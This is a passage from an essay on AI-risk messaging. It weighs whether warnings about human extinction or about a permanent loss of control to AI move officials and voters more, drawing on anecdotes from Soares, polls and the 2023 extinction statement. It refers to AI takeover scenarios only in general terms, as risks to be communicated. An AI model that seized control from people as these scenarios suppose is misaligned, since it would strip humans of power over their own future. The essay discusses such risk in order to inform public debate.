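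The title also leaves out the loss of the long-term future, which matters most to Soares. In a 2024 update on its mission, MIRI said it expected "human extinction and the loss of the future's potential value". Few people outside the field would know what the second part of that phrase meant.

### How people respond to each warning

Yudkowsky accepts that a blunt message may put some people off. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody has to say what is happening and then see how the world responds. So far, most of the evidence about that response is anecdotal.

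In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's supplement, Soares reports that elected officials have responded much better to frank talk about superintelligence than to attempts to steer them towards issues such as deepfakes. At one dinner, guests brought up terrorists using AI, and an official replied that he was more worried that somebody might, within three years, build self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity. But officials who agree to dine with people concerned about AI are probably more open to the subject than most. A campaigner who tried arguments other than extinction also had little success with them. When the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared the campaign's material, nobody took it up.

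These stories compare extinction with deepfakes, terrorism and copyright, but not with a permanent loss of control to AI, which is also an alarming message.

Governments began to take extinction more seriously in 2023, but the May statement can't have caused all of the change, because the White House had published a new federal research plan calling for work on existential risk a week earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasts that plan with the reaction of the White House press secretary, who had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months before. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did respond directly to the statement, writing that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully".

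Polls aren't much more help. Hardin's press release describes one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but some of the 95% may have had no opinion. The poll also doesn't show whether people were thinking about death, jobs or control. Kestin and Soares measured opinions before and after a talk about extinction, but didn't test a talk about losing control on a second audience.

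Researchers could settle part of the question by giving randomly chosen groups the same account of an AI takeover, except that in some versions everyone dies and in others people live on without power. The researchers could then ask participants how plausible they found the story and which laws they would support, and ask again a few months later.

Whatever the result, a warning about losing control has the advantage of needing fewer premises than a warning about extinction. A listener who decides that an AI would probably spare people has no reason to dismiss it. Some listeners support precautions even when they reject the claim about extinction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote in his endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he doubts AI is on course to cause extinction, but he thinks their proposals for global guardrails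 deserve serious consideration.
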